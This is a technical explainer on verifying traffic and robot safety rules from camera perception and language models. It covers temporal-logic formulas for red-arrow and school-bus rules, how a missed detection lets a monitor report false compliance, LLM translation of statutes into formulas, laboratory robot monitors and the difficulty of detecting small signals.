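# Checking Safety Rules from Camera Perception and Language in Vehicles and Robots

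## What a rule check based on cameras consists of

A rule check for a driverless car or a robot takes a rule written in ordinary language, such as "stop for a red light", and uses sensor data to determine whether the machine is following it. The check can run on a planned path before the car drives it, on the car's behaviour as it happens, or on a recording afterwards. It uses computer vision to turn images into statements about the world, then formal logic to turn those statements into a verdict. The verdict is always right if the statements are true, but computer vision gets them right only most of the time.

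### A red arrow, step by step

A car in California is approaching a junction in the left-turn lane. The signal over its lane is a red arrow, while the signals over the straight-ahead lanes to its right are green circles. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21453* prohibits a driver facing a steady red arrow from entering the intersection to make the movement the arrow indicates. The driver must stop at the marked limit line, or before the near crosswalk if there is no line, or before the intersection if there is neither, and stay there until a signal permits the movement. An engineer would probably start with a shorter rule, such as "do not cross the stop line on red."

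Engineers first turn the rule's text into something a program can evaluate. They break it into predicates, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the signal for the car's lane is red" or "the car's front bumper is over the stop line". From these they build a constraint, a condition that the car's behaviour must satisfy, such as "whenever the signal for the car's lane is red, the car does not cross the stop line". The part before the comma is the trigger, which determines when the rule applies, and the part after it is what the rule requires.

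Because the constraint covers a stretch of time, engineers often write it in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time. The basic ones are:

- *Always*: the car always stays within the speed limit.
- *Eventually*: a car facing a red light eventually stops.
- *Until*: the car stays behind the line until a signal permits the turn.

The red-arrow rule becomes "always (red → not crossing)", where → means "implies". The rule can be written in other ways, but they are not all equivalent.

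The predicates come from the perception module, the software that turns camera images and other sensor data into statements about the surroundings. It has to find the signals in the image and tell red from green and arrow from circle. Traditionally, this was done with a detector trained on labelled pictures. Newer systems often use a model related to the language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes the same inputs and outputs control actions. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) uses one of each. The VLM takes a frame from a simulated front camera and fills in a list of true-or-false predicates about the road, the weather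 and the people nearby. The VLA drives by setting throttle and steering, and a logic program uses the predicates to evaluate its actions.

Some predicates are harder to define than they sound. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (2026) lists the conditions for one vehicle to "follow" another. Both must be on a single unambiguous path with a gap between their bumpers, and the one in front must be the only nearest leader, with no other candidate within half a metre. The relation must also persist. A check has to establish all of this before it can test whether the follower is meeting its obligations to the car ahead.

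In the junction scene, the camera picks up a red arrow and some green circles, and the program has to decide which of them applies to this car, in this lane, for this manoeuvre. This is the question of relevance, and a mistake here reverses the result of the check. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21451* also allows a left turn on a circular green, as long as the driver yields. A program that matches the left-turn lane with the neighbouring lane's green circle will therefore wrongly conclude that the car may go, even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

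The program also has to estimate the distance to the stop line and project the car's motion forward, because a check made only when the bumper reaches the line is too late to prevent the offence. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at a moderate 3 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop, or 46 if the brakes take a second to act. Temporal logic can then give a robustness value, which measures by how much the car meets or breaks the constraint. A car that stops three metres short scores +3, and one that ends up half a metre over the line scores −0.5. The accuracy of this value depends on the accuracy of the distance estimate. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA to estimate the stop-line distance, and its estimates differed from those of an existing perception system by about 2.5 metres on average. Errors of that size would make a half-metre margin unreliable.

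A runtime monitor is a program that evaluates a constraint while the machine operates and reports or blocks violations. If the monitor predicts a violation, the car still has to respond. It can brake, switch to another plan or ask a human for help, and each response can fail in a different way.

### Why knowing the rule is not enough

A present-day language model can recite the red-arrow rule on request, but that does not mean it can follow the rule while driving. *AgentDrive* (2026) recounts an early test by Pei and colleagues in which GPT-4 did well on more than 700 multiple-choice theory questions, but no model passed the part with 54 hazard-perception videos. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that the models it tested were sound on basic rules but weak on right-of-way and spatial layout. The models in both studies are now old.

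Models often answer incorrectly even when given the right rule. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), general-purpose VLMs answered 58–63% of region-specific questions correctly when the prompt contained the applicable clause, and 40–46% when it contained an inapplicable clause from the same country's handbook. Junctions usually involve several rules at once, and according to *DriveCombo* (2026), models that identify single rules correctly may fail when several combine.

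Even if the model states all of this correctly, the car may still break the rule. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) put stationary obstacles in the path of a driving VLA in simulation. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's internal representation almost perfectly, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of the model's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned driving distance changed by only 0.41 metres. On recorded drives, the planned distance mostly tracked the car's own recent speed. When the researchers steered the model's path generator with the obstacle's exact position, collisions in the plans dropped to 14.5%, which shows that the model was able to brake. The study tested obstacles rather than red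 lights, but the same system has to turn an image of a red light into braking.

Other experiments also find that the written reasoning has little effect on the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the meaning of the reasoning in four driving VLAs. This altered the paths much less than blanking the cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a test that inserted rationales for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scene. The paths were nearly identical as long as the models still had camera images or the car's recent motion.

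General-purpose models can show a similar gap in a real car. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four of them steer a Toyota Corolla around a cone course. GPT-6 Astra finished it. Two of the others accurately diagnosed their mistakes after each failed attempt but then drove much as before. This is a good reason to keep the check separate from the model that drives. *Commit2Drive* (2026) observes that driving systems that guarantee a constraint mostly do so with rule-based programs outside the VLA.

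Even a detector that never misses a signal or mistakes its colour cannot determine on its own what the driver must do. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), a driver who has stopped at a red circle may turn right unless a sign prohibits it, but must yield to pedestrians and close traffic. The same turn is illegal at a red right-turn arrow. The driver's duty depends on the signal's shape, the intended manoeuvre and any posted sign, as well as on the colour.

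A model that recognises the colour of a traffic light more accurately does not necessarily stop better. Sudhakar and colleagues trained their VLA to report the state of the light relevant to the car, and its reports came to match the perception system's labels on red versus green about 94% of the time. On recorded drives, the share of planned paths that overshot the line at a red light, where the human driver had stayed behind it, fell only from 7.3% to 6.8%. Needless stops at green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

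### Three claims that sound alike

When an engineer reports that a car "passed the red-light check", the sentence could mean any of three things.

Cameras cannot test whether a formula captures a rule, because that is a question of law and language. The UK Highway Code advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions. In their own reasonable interpretation of this advice, Dagda and colleagues set the speed limit at the lowest of four thresholds, for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. German law requires a "sufficient" distance between cars. Maierhofer and colleagues used court rulings and legal experts to give that word a number, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025).

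It could also mean that the perceived scene satisfies the formula, which is all the logic itself can establish. Dagda and colleagues' best model passes 97.6% of its rule checks, but they note that such results hold "under the supplied scene information". This caveat matters because a VLM fills in the predicates for both training and scoring, so a pedestrian it misses counts in neither.

A passing verdict could also mean that the real scene satisfies the formula, which is what other road users care about and regulators look at. In 2025, for example, federal regulators investigated Waymo after its driverless cars passed stopped school buses. We can apply a verdict on the perceived scene to the real one only if perception is right about every predicate that affects the verdict.

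The claims can fail separately. Suppose the formula for the red-arrow scene reads "if any red light is visible, do not cross". A car going straight will then stop at its green circle, even if it perceives the scene and applies the formula without error. If the formula is correct but the program assigns the green circle to the left-turn lane, the perceived scene satisfies the rule and the car turns left through a red arrow.

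### How a missed light passes the check

The commonest way for the perceived and the real scene to part company is also the quietest. It follows from what "implies" means in logic. Here is the truth table for "red implies stop":

| The signal is red | The car stops | "Red implies stop" |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

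The formula is false only in the row where the light is red and the car does not stop. In the bottom two rows the trigger is false, so the rule counts as satisfied whatever the car does. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It is usually harmless, since a car that drives through a green light has not broken the red-light rule.

If the camera misses a red light and the car drives on, the real scene matches the second row, a violation. But the monitor checks the perceived scene, which has no red light, so it applies the fourth row, returns "true" and raises no alarm. The opposite error is much easier to notice. If the perception module mistakes a green light for a red one, either the car stops for no reason or the monitor reports a violation that a person can investigate.

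Suppose a car approaches 1,000 red lights, and its perception module misses 20 of them. The car drives through those 20 and stops at the rest. A monitor that relies on the same module and counts every approach reports 1,000 passes out of 1,000. If it leaves out approaches where the module detected no red light, it reports 980 out of 980. Both methods give 100% compliance, even though the car ran 20 red lights.

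Beatty and Bryant described this problem in 1994 as "antecedent failure", according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a typical example, in which the requirement that an acknowledgement follow every request within ten time units holds in a run where no request arrives. Commercial model checkers, programs that test a design against a formal property, now check for vacuous passes as a standard step, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

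That remedy works poorly on the road. A rule about red arrows is correctly inactive for most of any drive, because most of the road has no red arrows. A warning that the rule's trigger never fired would therefore look the same whether there was no arrow or the system missed one. To tell the two apart, the car needs other evidence, such as a map that lists the signal or a second sensor. Dagda and colleagues take the next best approach, scoring each rule as satisfied (+1), violated (−1) or inactive (0) and leaving inactive rules out of the average so that they cannot inflate the score. But if the VLM misses the only pedestrian at a crossing, the yielding rule is inactive, and the driving model receives no penalty for failing to yield.

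### From known states to camera images

In the work that Manas and colleagues survey, researchers first formalised traffic law by hand, a few provisions at a time. Rizaldi and colleagues encoded several rules in a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, and verified some of them mechanically. Esterle and colleagues wrote German highway rules in temporal logic, and Maierhofer and colleagues did the same for interstate driving and later for urban intersections. A program could then test whether a trajectory obeyed the encoded rules, provided the positions and speeds were known. Runtime monitors later ran such tests in the vehicle, where they could reject a plan or trigger emergency braking.

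*PerceMon*, by Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), applied temporal logic to the output of perception, monitoring object detectors and trackers in a simulator. Hand-written rule systems, meanwhile, were proving brittle as exceptions accumulated. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for turning to language models, but they also warn that such models reason slowly for a task that needs control within milliseconds. In the system by Cai and colleagues that the 2025 survey describes, one module retrieves the applicable traffic laws and a language model interprets them for the planner. By 2026 VLMs were supplying the predicates themselves, as in the work of Dagda and colleagues. The same year, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues built a monitor that infers safety-relevant quantities from images and attaches a statistical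 guarantee to its verdicts, described in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*. The guarantee limits how much errors in perception can distort the check, at least in scenes that resemble the calibration data.

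## Writing a rule as a condition that can be tested

All of these systems need a rule that someone has already written as a formula. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) follows Rizaldi and colleagues in dividing that work into two jobs. Codification gives the rule a logical form, and concretization settles what each predicate means on a real road. An engineer who starts from a statute has to:

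1. find the rules that apply in the place where the car is driving;
2. split each rule into its trigger, the duty it imposes, its exceptions and the condition that ends the duty;
3. list the predicates that these parts need;
4. name a sensor or other source that could supply each predicate.

One example is the rule "stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until they are off". The stop arm is a hinged stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Regulators investigated Waymo over this rule, which is harder to write as a testable condition than it looks.

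### From the statute to a list of predicates

The United States has no single school-bus law. A review for Congress by NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, covered the rules in 54 jurisdictions. According to NHTSA, every state prohibits passing a stopped bus from behind while its lights flash and its stop arm is out, but an oncoming driver has to stop only in certain situations.

The condition that requires drivers to stop for a school bus varies by state. The Texas Department of Public Safety tells drivers to stop if the bus shows flashing red lights or a stop sign. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *School Bus Safety* page describes the duty as starting when the lights are flashing and the stop arm is fully extended. An engineer would write "or" for Texas and "and" for Minnesota, and the two formulas would give different results for a bus whose lights are flashing but whose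 arm has jammed partway.

The condition for driving on also varies by state. A Texas driver may go once the bus moves, the bus driver waves the car on, or the signal turns off. In Pennsylvania, according to the legal website FindLaw, drivers wait until the lights have stopped and the sign is back in. According to Iowa's transport department, a driver behind the bus waits until the arm is in and the bus is moving again, while an oncoming driver waits only until the arm is in.

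Most exceptions concern divided roads. Texas exempts drivers if open space or a physical barrier separates the roadways, but a shared left-turn lane does not count. In New York, drivers must stop even for a bus on the far side of a divided highway.

The example rule combines the Texas trigger with the Pennsylvania end condition. The change from "or" in the trigger to "and" in the end condition is easy to get wrong. "Lights or arm" stops being true only when the lights are off *and* the arm is in. If an engineer used "or" in the end condition too, the car could go as soon as the arm folded, even with the lights still flashing.

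| Predicate | True when | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| *bus* | a school bus is standing on the road ahead | camera for the type of vehicle, radar or lidar for its speed |
| *lights* | its red lights are flashing | a few seconds of camera images |
| *arm* | its stop arm is out | camera |
| *exempt* | the car is oncoming and the roadways are separate | map, with camera or lidar as a cross-check |
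| *passed* | the car's front bumper is beyond the legal stopping point | lidar or camera distance estimate |
| *stopped* | the car is stationary, with no vehicle between it and the bus | wheel-speed sensors and camera |

A flashing lamp is dark for part of every cycle, so a program that checks single frames could report that the signal had ended when it was only between flashes. The *lights* predicate therefore has to cover at least one full cycle. It should also count the lamps as off only when the camera has a clear view of them and they are dark. Otherwise the rule would let the car go when a van blocked the camera's view of the lamps.

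Each predicate also needs a type. *REDriver* (2024), a system for enforcing traffic rules at runtime, uses a ready-made vocabulary. In it, speed is a number in metres per second, the traffic light's colour is yellow, green, red or black, and blinking is a separate true-or-false value. The vocabulary has a function for the distance to an object ahead, but a school-bus rule would need new entries for the bus's lamps and arm.

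### Why the formula needs "until"

The rule's trigger, *signal*, is true when there is a *bus*, its *lights* or *arm* is on, and the car is not *exempt*. *Off* is true when neither the lights nor the arm is on.

A first attempt might be "always (*signal* → eventually *stopped*)". This formula lets the car stop for three seconds and then drive past the bus while children are still crossing, as long as it stops again later. If *stopped* means only "stationary", any drive that ends with the car parked after the last signal satisfies the formula, even if the car never stops for the bus.

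Removing "eventually" gives "always (*signal* → *stopped*)". This forbids moving off early, but even lawful drivers violate it. The lights come on while the car is moving, and the formula is false until the car has braked to a stop.

The rule needs one condition for the approach and another for the wait:

- always (*signal* → (not *passed* until *off*))
- always ((*signal* and *stopped*) → (*stopped* until *off*))

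In the usual notation, with G for "always", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and W for a form of "until", the full rule is:

**G(signal → (¬passed W off)) ∧ G((signal ∧ stopped) → (stopped W off))**

The condition on *passed* keeps the car behind the bus, and leaves it room to brake. The condition on *stopped* catches a car that pulls up correctly and then creeps forward. Here is how the three versions judge three drives, each of which ends with the car parked at home:

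| What the car does | "Eventually stopped" | "Always stopped" | With "until" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes, waits until the signals are off, drives on | pass | fail | pass |
| Stops for three seconds, passes the bus with its lights flashing | pass | fail | fail |
| Never stops for the bus | pass | fail | fail |

Only the version with "until" separates the lawful drive from the other two.

W is the "weak until" operator. The ordinary until also requires the end condition to come true eventually, so a car still waiting when the recording stops would fail. Under the weak until, that car passes.

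The formula still reports a violation if the lights come on when the car is five metres from the bus, even though no driver could comply. An engineer would add a condition to the trigger that the car had room to stop. Iowa's law deals with the same problem by requiring drivers to slow to 20 mph when the bus shows its amber warning lights. At that speed, a car braking at 3 m/s² stops in about 13 metres.

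Other traffic rules take the same form. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) writes the rule for turning right at a "no turn on red" sign as "stop until green". Without the sign, the end condition becomes "green, or red with the way ahead clear". The UK Highway Code tells drivers at a stop sign to wait for a safe gap, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) adds that the gap must last until the car enters the junction.

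"Eventually" can weaken a formula even when "until" is present. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used language models to translate Virginia's driving code into temporal logic. Its main example is the duty to pull over for an emergency vehicle. In outline, the formula requires that whenever such a vehicle approaches with lights and siren, the car *eventually* stands at the edge of the road and stays there until the vehicle has passed. The formula sets no deadline, so a car that ignores an ambulance and parks by the kerb hours later also satisfies it, because the ambulance has already passed by then.

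### Ways of producing the conditions

Writing formulas by hand gives an expert control over all these choices, but it is slow. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) describes the usual steps as analysing the rule's logic, writing the formula and choosing the thresholds. Virginia's driving code has 207 numbered sections. According to Saha and colleagues, earlier researchers judged 114 of them relevant to automated driving and wrote formulas for six. Saha and colleagues then tried to automate the writing of formulas for the other 108.

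Those sections average 273 words, and language models translate them into formulas inconsistently. Saha and colleagues generated four drafts of each formula, using two models at two randomness settings. The drafts agreed in meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% on a standard collection of short robot instructions. To resolve the differences, a program turns each draft into an automaton, a step-by-step machine that accepts or rejects sequences of events, and finds sequences on which the drafts disagree. Language-model judges then compare each sequence with the legal text, and their verdicts go back to the models that wrote the drafts. This helps because judging one sequence is easier for a model than writing a complete formula.

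The process produced a final formula for 107 of the 108 sections, but one of those formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human reviewers judged whether a short sequence of events that the formula rejects really broke the law. It did in 89 cases, or 84%. This test can expose a formula that is too strict but not one that is too lenient, such as the ambulance rule, because reviewers never saw the behaviour that a formula accepts. The 84% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the share of formulas that are right.

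More structure in the prompt may also help. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to identify the agent, action, condition, exception and type of duty in a rule, describe the scene the rule assumes, and only then write code in Prolog, a logic programming language. The model also had to list facts that the rule leaves out. For a ban on overtaking in the oncoming lane where there is a solid white line, one such fact is that the line separates opposing traffic. On 20 rules drawn from German court decisions about solid white lines, this method got 15 right, while direct translation with 19 worked examples got 12. With 20 rules, a gap of three is weak evidence at best.

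A system can also look up the legal text while driving instead of using a formula. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, DriveReg. A VLM describes the scene and writes a search query. The search covers city and state law, drivers' manuals and selected court cases, first by paragraph and then by sentence. A language model sorts the results into mandatory rules and safety guidelines, then judges whether each available action, such as "turn left while slowing down", is lawful and whether it is safe.

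Looking up the law helps most in difficult cases. In written scenarios that involve local peculiarities or at least three rules, GPT-4o alone correctly judged the legality of 86% of actions, while DriveReg, which runs on the same model, reached 99%. On real camera scenes from Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore, DriveReg's accuracy was 91–95%. Some of its errors on these scenes were perception errors, such as mistaking a solid lane marking for a broken one.

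A great advantage of DriveReg is that an engineer can change the law it applies by changing the documents. But it produces a verdict on a single action, with an explanation, rather than a formula that someone could inspect in advance or run again on the next frame. "Stay stopped until the lights are off" is a condition over a period of time, so the system would have to keep reaching the same verdict throughout the wait. Each decision also takes one to two seconds, which is better suited to choosing a manoeuvre than to emergency braking.

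*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives a list of requirements for each type of scene. It divides Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and describes traffic scenes with 227 tags, such as "T-intersection". The system retrieves a provision only if the scene has all the tags that provision requires. A language model then turns the retrieved text into a list of what the car must and must not do.

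The method depends on accurate tags. An untrained model found 96% of the correct tags for a provision, but only 19% of the tags it proposed were right. For example, it would add "intersection" or "crosswalk" to a provision that mentioned traffic lights but neither of those. Training raised the share of proposed tags that were right to 76%, almost without reducing the share of correct tags found. A missing tag makes a provision apply too widely, which someone will probably notice. An extra tag is harder to notice because it excludes the provision from scenes that lack that tag, so the car passes without being checked against it. The same happens when the camera misses a tag.

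With the trained tags, the derived requirements scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, roughly twice the scores of the best alternative. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with human-written requirements. It is a weak test of legal meaning, since "must stop" and "must not stop" share most of their words. Jian and colleagues also ran the method as a live monitor on 20 automated driving systems in a Chinese competition. Experts confirmed the violations it reported, and 17 of the 20 systems crossed lane markings illegally. The monitor received the positions of all vehicles directly, and the surrounding traffic was virtual.

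### What robots need, and a typed schema

A household or laboratory robot has no traffic code, but its rules resemble traffic rules in form. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for robots that plan with language models, sorts them into three types:

- A *factual* constraint must hold at every step, for example that the blender's blade never spins while a hand is inside.
- A *causal* constraint fixes an order: release the pressure before opening the pressure cooker.
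- A *temporal* constraint sets a time window, such as turning off the stove within two steps.

Factual, causal and temporal constraints all translate into temporal logic. Factual constraints use "always", causal ones can use "until" (the lid stays closed until the pressure is released), and temporal ones use "eventually" with a deadline. The school-bus rule mixes the types, since the car must hold a state until an event occurs. Order matters especially in long tasks. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) treat following a task's order and preconditions as a separate branch of safety, which they call procedural safety.

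Stating the rule explicitly helps a great deal. The models in the *SafeMind* tests, now old, avoided violations in 59–91% of tasks whose instructions spelled out the constraint, but in only 5–12% of tasks where the instruction itself was dangerous and the model had to notice this unaided. Of the explicit constraints, every robot system followed temporal ones least often, probably because language models miscount steps. A program evaluating a formula would not miscount. *SafeMind* nevertheless uses GPT-4 as its judge, on the grounds that everyday instructions vary too much to be translated reliably into logic.

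Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, tried to make that translation reliable by narrowing its target. A language model does not write a free formula. It fills in a form with six fields, and a program turns the form into a runtime monitor. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, the form looks like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
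| Constraint type | chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | the destination container does not already hold an incompatible substance |
| Severity | high |
| Response | block the action |

The constraint type selects one of the checks that programmers wrote in advance, and the actions covered serve as the trigger. Exceptions and end conditions have no separate fields, so a rule like the school-bus rule would need a new kind of check.

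For training and testing, Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from laboratory manuals, hazard statements, chemical references and experts, and expanded them to 812 examples by paraphrasing. They then tested the trained system on types of source it had not seen. It named the right actions fairly well, scoring 79 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both omissions and extras, but its condition exactly matched the correct one in only 23.1% of cases. The second figure somewhat understates the system's accuracy, because exact matching treats "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different.

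The monitors still improved. In a simulated laboratory, unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of episodes with monitors built from the untrained base model's translations, and in 23.8% with those built from the trained system's. Both conditions had monitors, so the comparison measures the effect of better translations, not of adding a monitor. The safety layer also logged these events itself, so a hazard its monitors overlooked might not have been counted, as with the missed red light.

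A separate test avoids this by scoring outcomes independently. Yang and colleagues replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. Monitors built from the correct, human-checked forms caught 54 of the 70, and monitors built from the learned translation caught 41. The missed cases divide into two kinds:

- *Translation errors* account for 13 cases. The schema could express the rule, but the model filled in the form wrongly.
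- *Coverage errors* account for 16. No existing check could express the rule, for example because it required tracking the heat from a reaction, so even a perfect translation missed them.

Coverage errors outnumbered translation errors in this test. Better models can reduce translation errors, but only people can remove coverage errors, by extending the schema. In the replay, choosing the right ready-made check at the right moment mattered more than the wording of the condition. Rules from familiar kinds of source led to much more accurate conditions than rules from unseen ones, but the monitors caught almost the same share of hazards, 58.6% against 58.2%.

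Coverage errors were also the main weakness Saha and colleagues found in their Virginia formulas. Their vocabulary of 352 predicates had no entries for many distances and speeds, and the formulas tended to leave those out. The section on aggressive driving lists speeding, following too closely and several other offences, but the resulting formula was "never drive aggressively", with a single predicate for the whole list. The formula is valid, but no sensor can evaluate it. LabGuard's compiler handles this better because it rejects any form it has no check for. An engineer can count the rejected rules but can't tell from a formula alone that it was oversimplified.

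LabGuard tests language but not vision, because its simulator directly reports the contents, volume and temperature of every container. In a real laboratory, a camera would see a clear liquid whether the beaker held hydrochloric acid or water. The robot would have to read labels or record every transfer, and mistakes in either would add to the translation and coverage errors.

### Vague words, conflicts and borders

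Some rules resist formalisation because the text leaves a number open. The German rule on following distance is an example: the gap must be "large enough" to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) turns this into a formula from the physics of braking. If *v* is the car's speed, *a* its maximum braking, *t* its reaction time, and *v*₁ and *a*₁ the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead, the safe distance is:

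*d* = *v*²/2*a* − *v*₁²/2*a*₁ + *vt*

With both vehicles at 50 km/h, equal brakes and a one-second reaction time, this formula gives a minimum distance of 14 metres. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the car behind only at 6 m/s², the minimum is 18 metres. The German rule of thumb that Manas and colleagues mention, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 25 metres. A car following at 20 metres would therefore meet the first two minimums but break the German rule.

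"Safe speed" is harder to define, because no single physical formula determines it. Engineers can set thresholds by judgement, as Dagda and colleagues did for the Highway Code, or derive them from how people drive. In the survey by Manas and colleagues, one project derived its limit for interfering with another lane from hundreds of recorded lane changes, and another allowed 5% over the speed limit to match real enforcement. Thresholds based on human behaviour help a car drive like the traffic around it, but they also copy the violations people routinely commit without penalty. Either way, choosing the threshold is a legal decision, so it should be recorded where lawyers can find it.

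Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose a car in Virginia is waiting behind a school bus when an ambulance comes up from behind. The school-bus rule requires the car to stay stopped, and the ambulance rule requires it to move to the edge of the road. If an engineer joins the two formulas with "and", no behaviour satisfies the result, and the monitor reports a violation whatever the car does. One remedy that Manas and colleagues describe is a rulebook, which ranks the rules so that the car breaks the less important one. Another is to write exceptions as layers over a basic rule, such as permission to cross a solid line with caution to get round a stalled vehicle. A monitor can then record that a manoeuvre broke the basic rule but fell under an exception. Layers work only for conflicts that someone foresaw. A ranking also covers unforeseen conflicts, but it requires someone to decide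 in advance which rules matter more.

Finally, the correct formula depends on where the car is. When a school bus stops, a car behind it must stop 20 feet away in Minnesota but 15 feet away in Iowa, where it must also wait for the bus to move, not just for the arm to fold. DriveReg correctly classified a right turn at a red light, which is often legal in the United States, as illegal in Singapore. Laws also change on fixed dates, so the car needs the version in force at the time. Manas and colleagues see a risk that language models will misread local law. They describe a more cautious alternative in which legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English, and a program converts them into logic the same way every time. Jian and colleagues attached their derived requirements to digital maps of more than 1,500 km of road in nine robotaxi regions of the United States and China. A car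 can use such a map to select the state's school-bus rule, but its sensors still have to detect the bus.

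## Recognising signals and signs reliably

To tell whether a school bus's lights are flashing or a traffic signal is red, the perception module has to find a small bright object in a large image, identify its colour and shape, and track it as the car moves.

### From an image to a named sign

Most systems detect first and classify second. A detector searches the whole image and draws a box around everything that looks like a signal or a sign. A classifier then labels the contents of each box, for example "red left arrow" or "speed limit 50". *Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception* (Lu, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind whose detector is a version of YOLO, a widely used family that searches an image in a single pass. Such networks normally shrink the image in stages, which can erase a distant sign, so Lu and colleagues added a step that rearranges the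 pixels without discarding any.

Many signs also carry text. A classifier can treat common wording such as "speed limit 50" as its own sign type. The wording on plates such as "school days 7–9 am" varies too much for that, so a separate program has to read the text.

A system that misses the text on a sign can get the rule wrong. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) drove a test vehicle along 1.4 km of university roads and placed 34 signs on a three-dimensional map. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, named each sign's type, and a VLM called LLaVA wrote out its rule. Two of the parking signs include a line of Chinese telling drivers to park facing outwards, but neither of LLaVA's rules mentions this. LLaVA also wrote different rules for two signs of the same type, "emergency station". One rule requires drivers to keep access clear and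 yield to pedestrians, and the other restricts stopping nearby. Zhao and colleagues give no error rate for the drive, so it shows that the parts can work together but doesn't measure their reliability.

The last step is tracking, which links detections of the same object from one image to the next. At 50 km/h, a car takes 3.6 seconds to drive from 100 metres to 50 metres away from a traffic light, and a camera at 20 frames per second captures 72 images in that time. A tracker predicts where the light should appear in each new image and matches it with what the detector finds there. It can then ignore one bad image or recognise that a lamp is flashing.

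However, tracking delays recognition. If the tracker needs five matching images before it reports that a light has turned red, it adds a quarter of a second, during which the car travels 3.5 metres. Tracking also helps only when errors differ from image to image, and a lamp that is too dim to detect in one image is probably too dim in the next.

### Which mistakes are dangerous

Engineers measure a detector's errors with two numbers:

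- *Recall* is the share of real red lights that the detector reports as red.
- *Precision* is the share of its "red" reports that are correct.

The module in the earlier example, which missed 20 of 1,000 red lights, had a recall of 98%. If it also reported 10 green lights as red, its precision was 980 out of 990, or about 99%.

An engineer can trade precision for recall, or the reverse, by changing the detector's confidence threshold. The detector gives each candidate a confidence score and discards those below the threshold. Suppose there are 100 red lights. With a high threshold, the detector finds 95 of them and raises 2 false alarms, so recall is 95% and precision is 98%. With a lower threshold, it finds 99 but raises 20 false alarms, so recall rises to 99% and precision falls to 83%.

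The right threshold depends on the rule:

| What the module looks for | If it misses a real one | If it reports a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | the car runs the light | the car stops for nothing, and someone may hit it from behind |
| Green arrow | the car waits too long | the car turns across oncoming traffic |
| "No turn on red" sign | the car makes an illegal turn | the car waits too long |
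| "End of speed limit" sign | the car stays slow | the car speeds up too early |

Recall matters most for signs and signals that restrict the car, and precision matters most for those that permit something. A single misreading can be both a missed detection and a false one. If the classifier reads a "30" sign as "80", it misses the 30 and reports a false 80, and the car will speed. If it reads an "80" sign as "30", the car only drives too slowly, although that is also a hazard on a motorway.

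### How few pixels a lamp covers

Signals and signs are hard to detect mainly because they are small. The width of an object in an image, in pixels, is:

*width in pixels* = (*focal length* × *real width*) / (*distance* × *width of one pixel on the sensor*)

The test vehicle that Zhao and colleagues used has Basler acA2440-20gc cameras, some with 8 mm lenses and some with 12 mm lenses. The sensor has 2,448 × 2,048 pixels, each 3.45 micrometres wide. For a signal lamp 0.3 metres across, the formula gives:

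| Lens | Horizontal field of view | Lamp at 50 m | Lamp at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 56° | 14 pixels wide | 7 pixels wide |
| 12 mm | 39° | 21 pixels wide | 10 pixels wide |

At 100 metres, the 8 mm camera records the lamp in about 38 of its 5 million pixels. That may be enough to tell red from green, but an arrow seven pixels wide looks much like a circle, and the verdict in the Californian junction scene depended on telling the two shapes apart. A longer lens puts more pixels on the lamp but narrows the view, so a signal mounted to one side can leave the frame as the car gets close.

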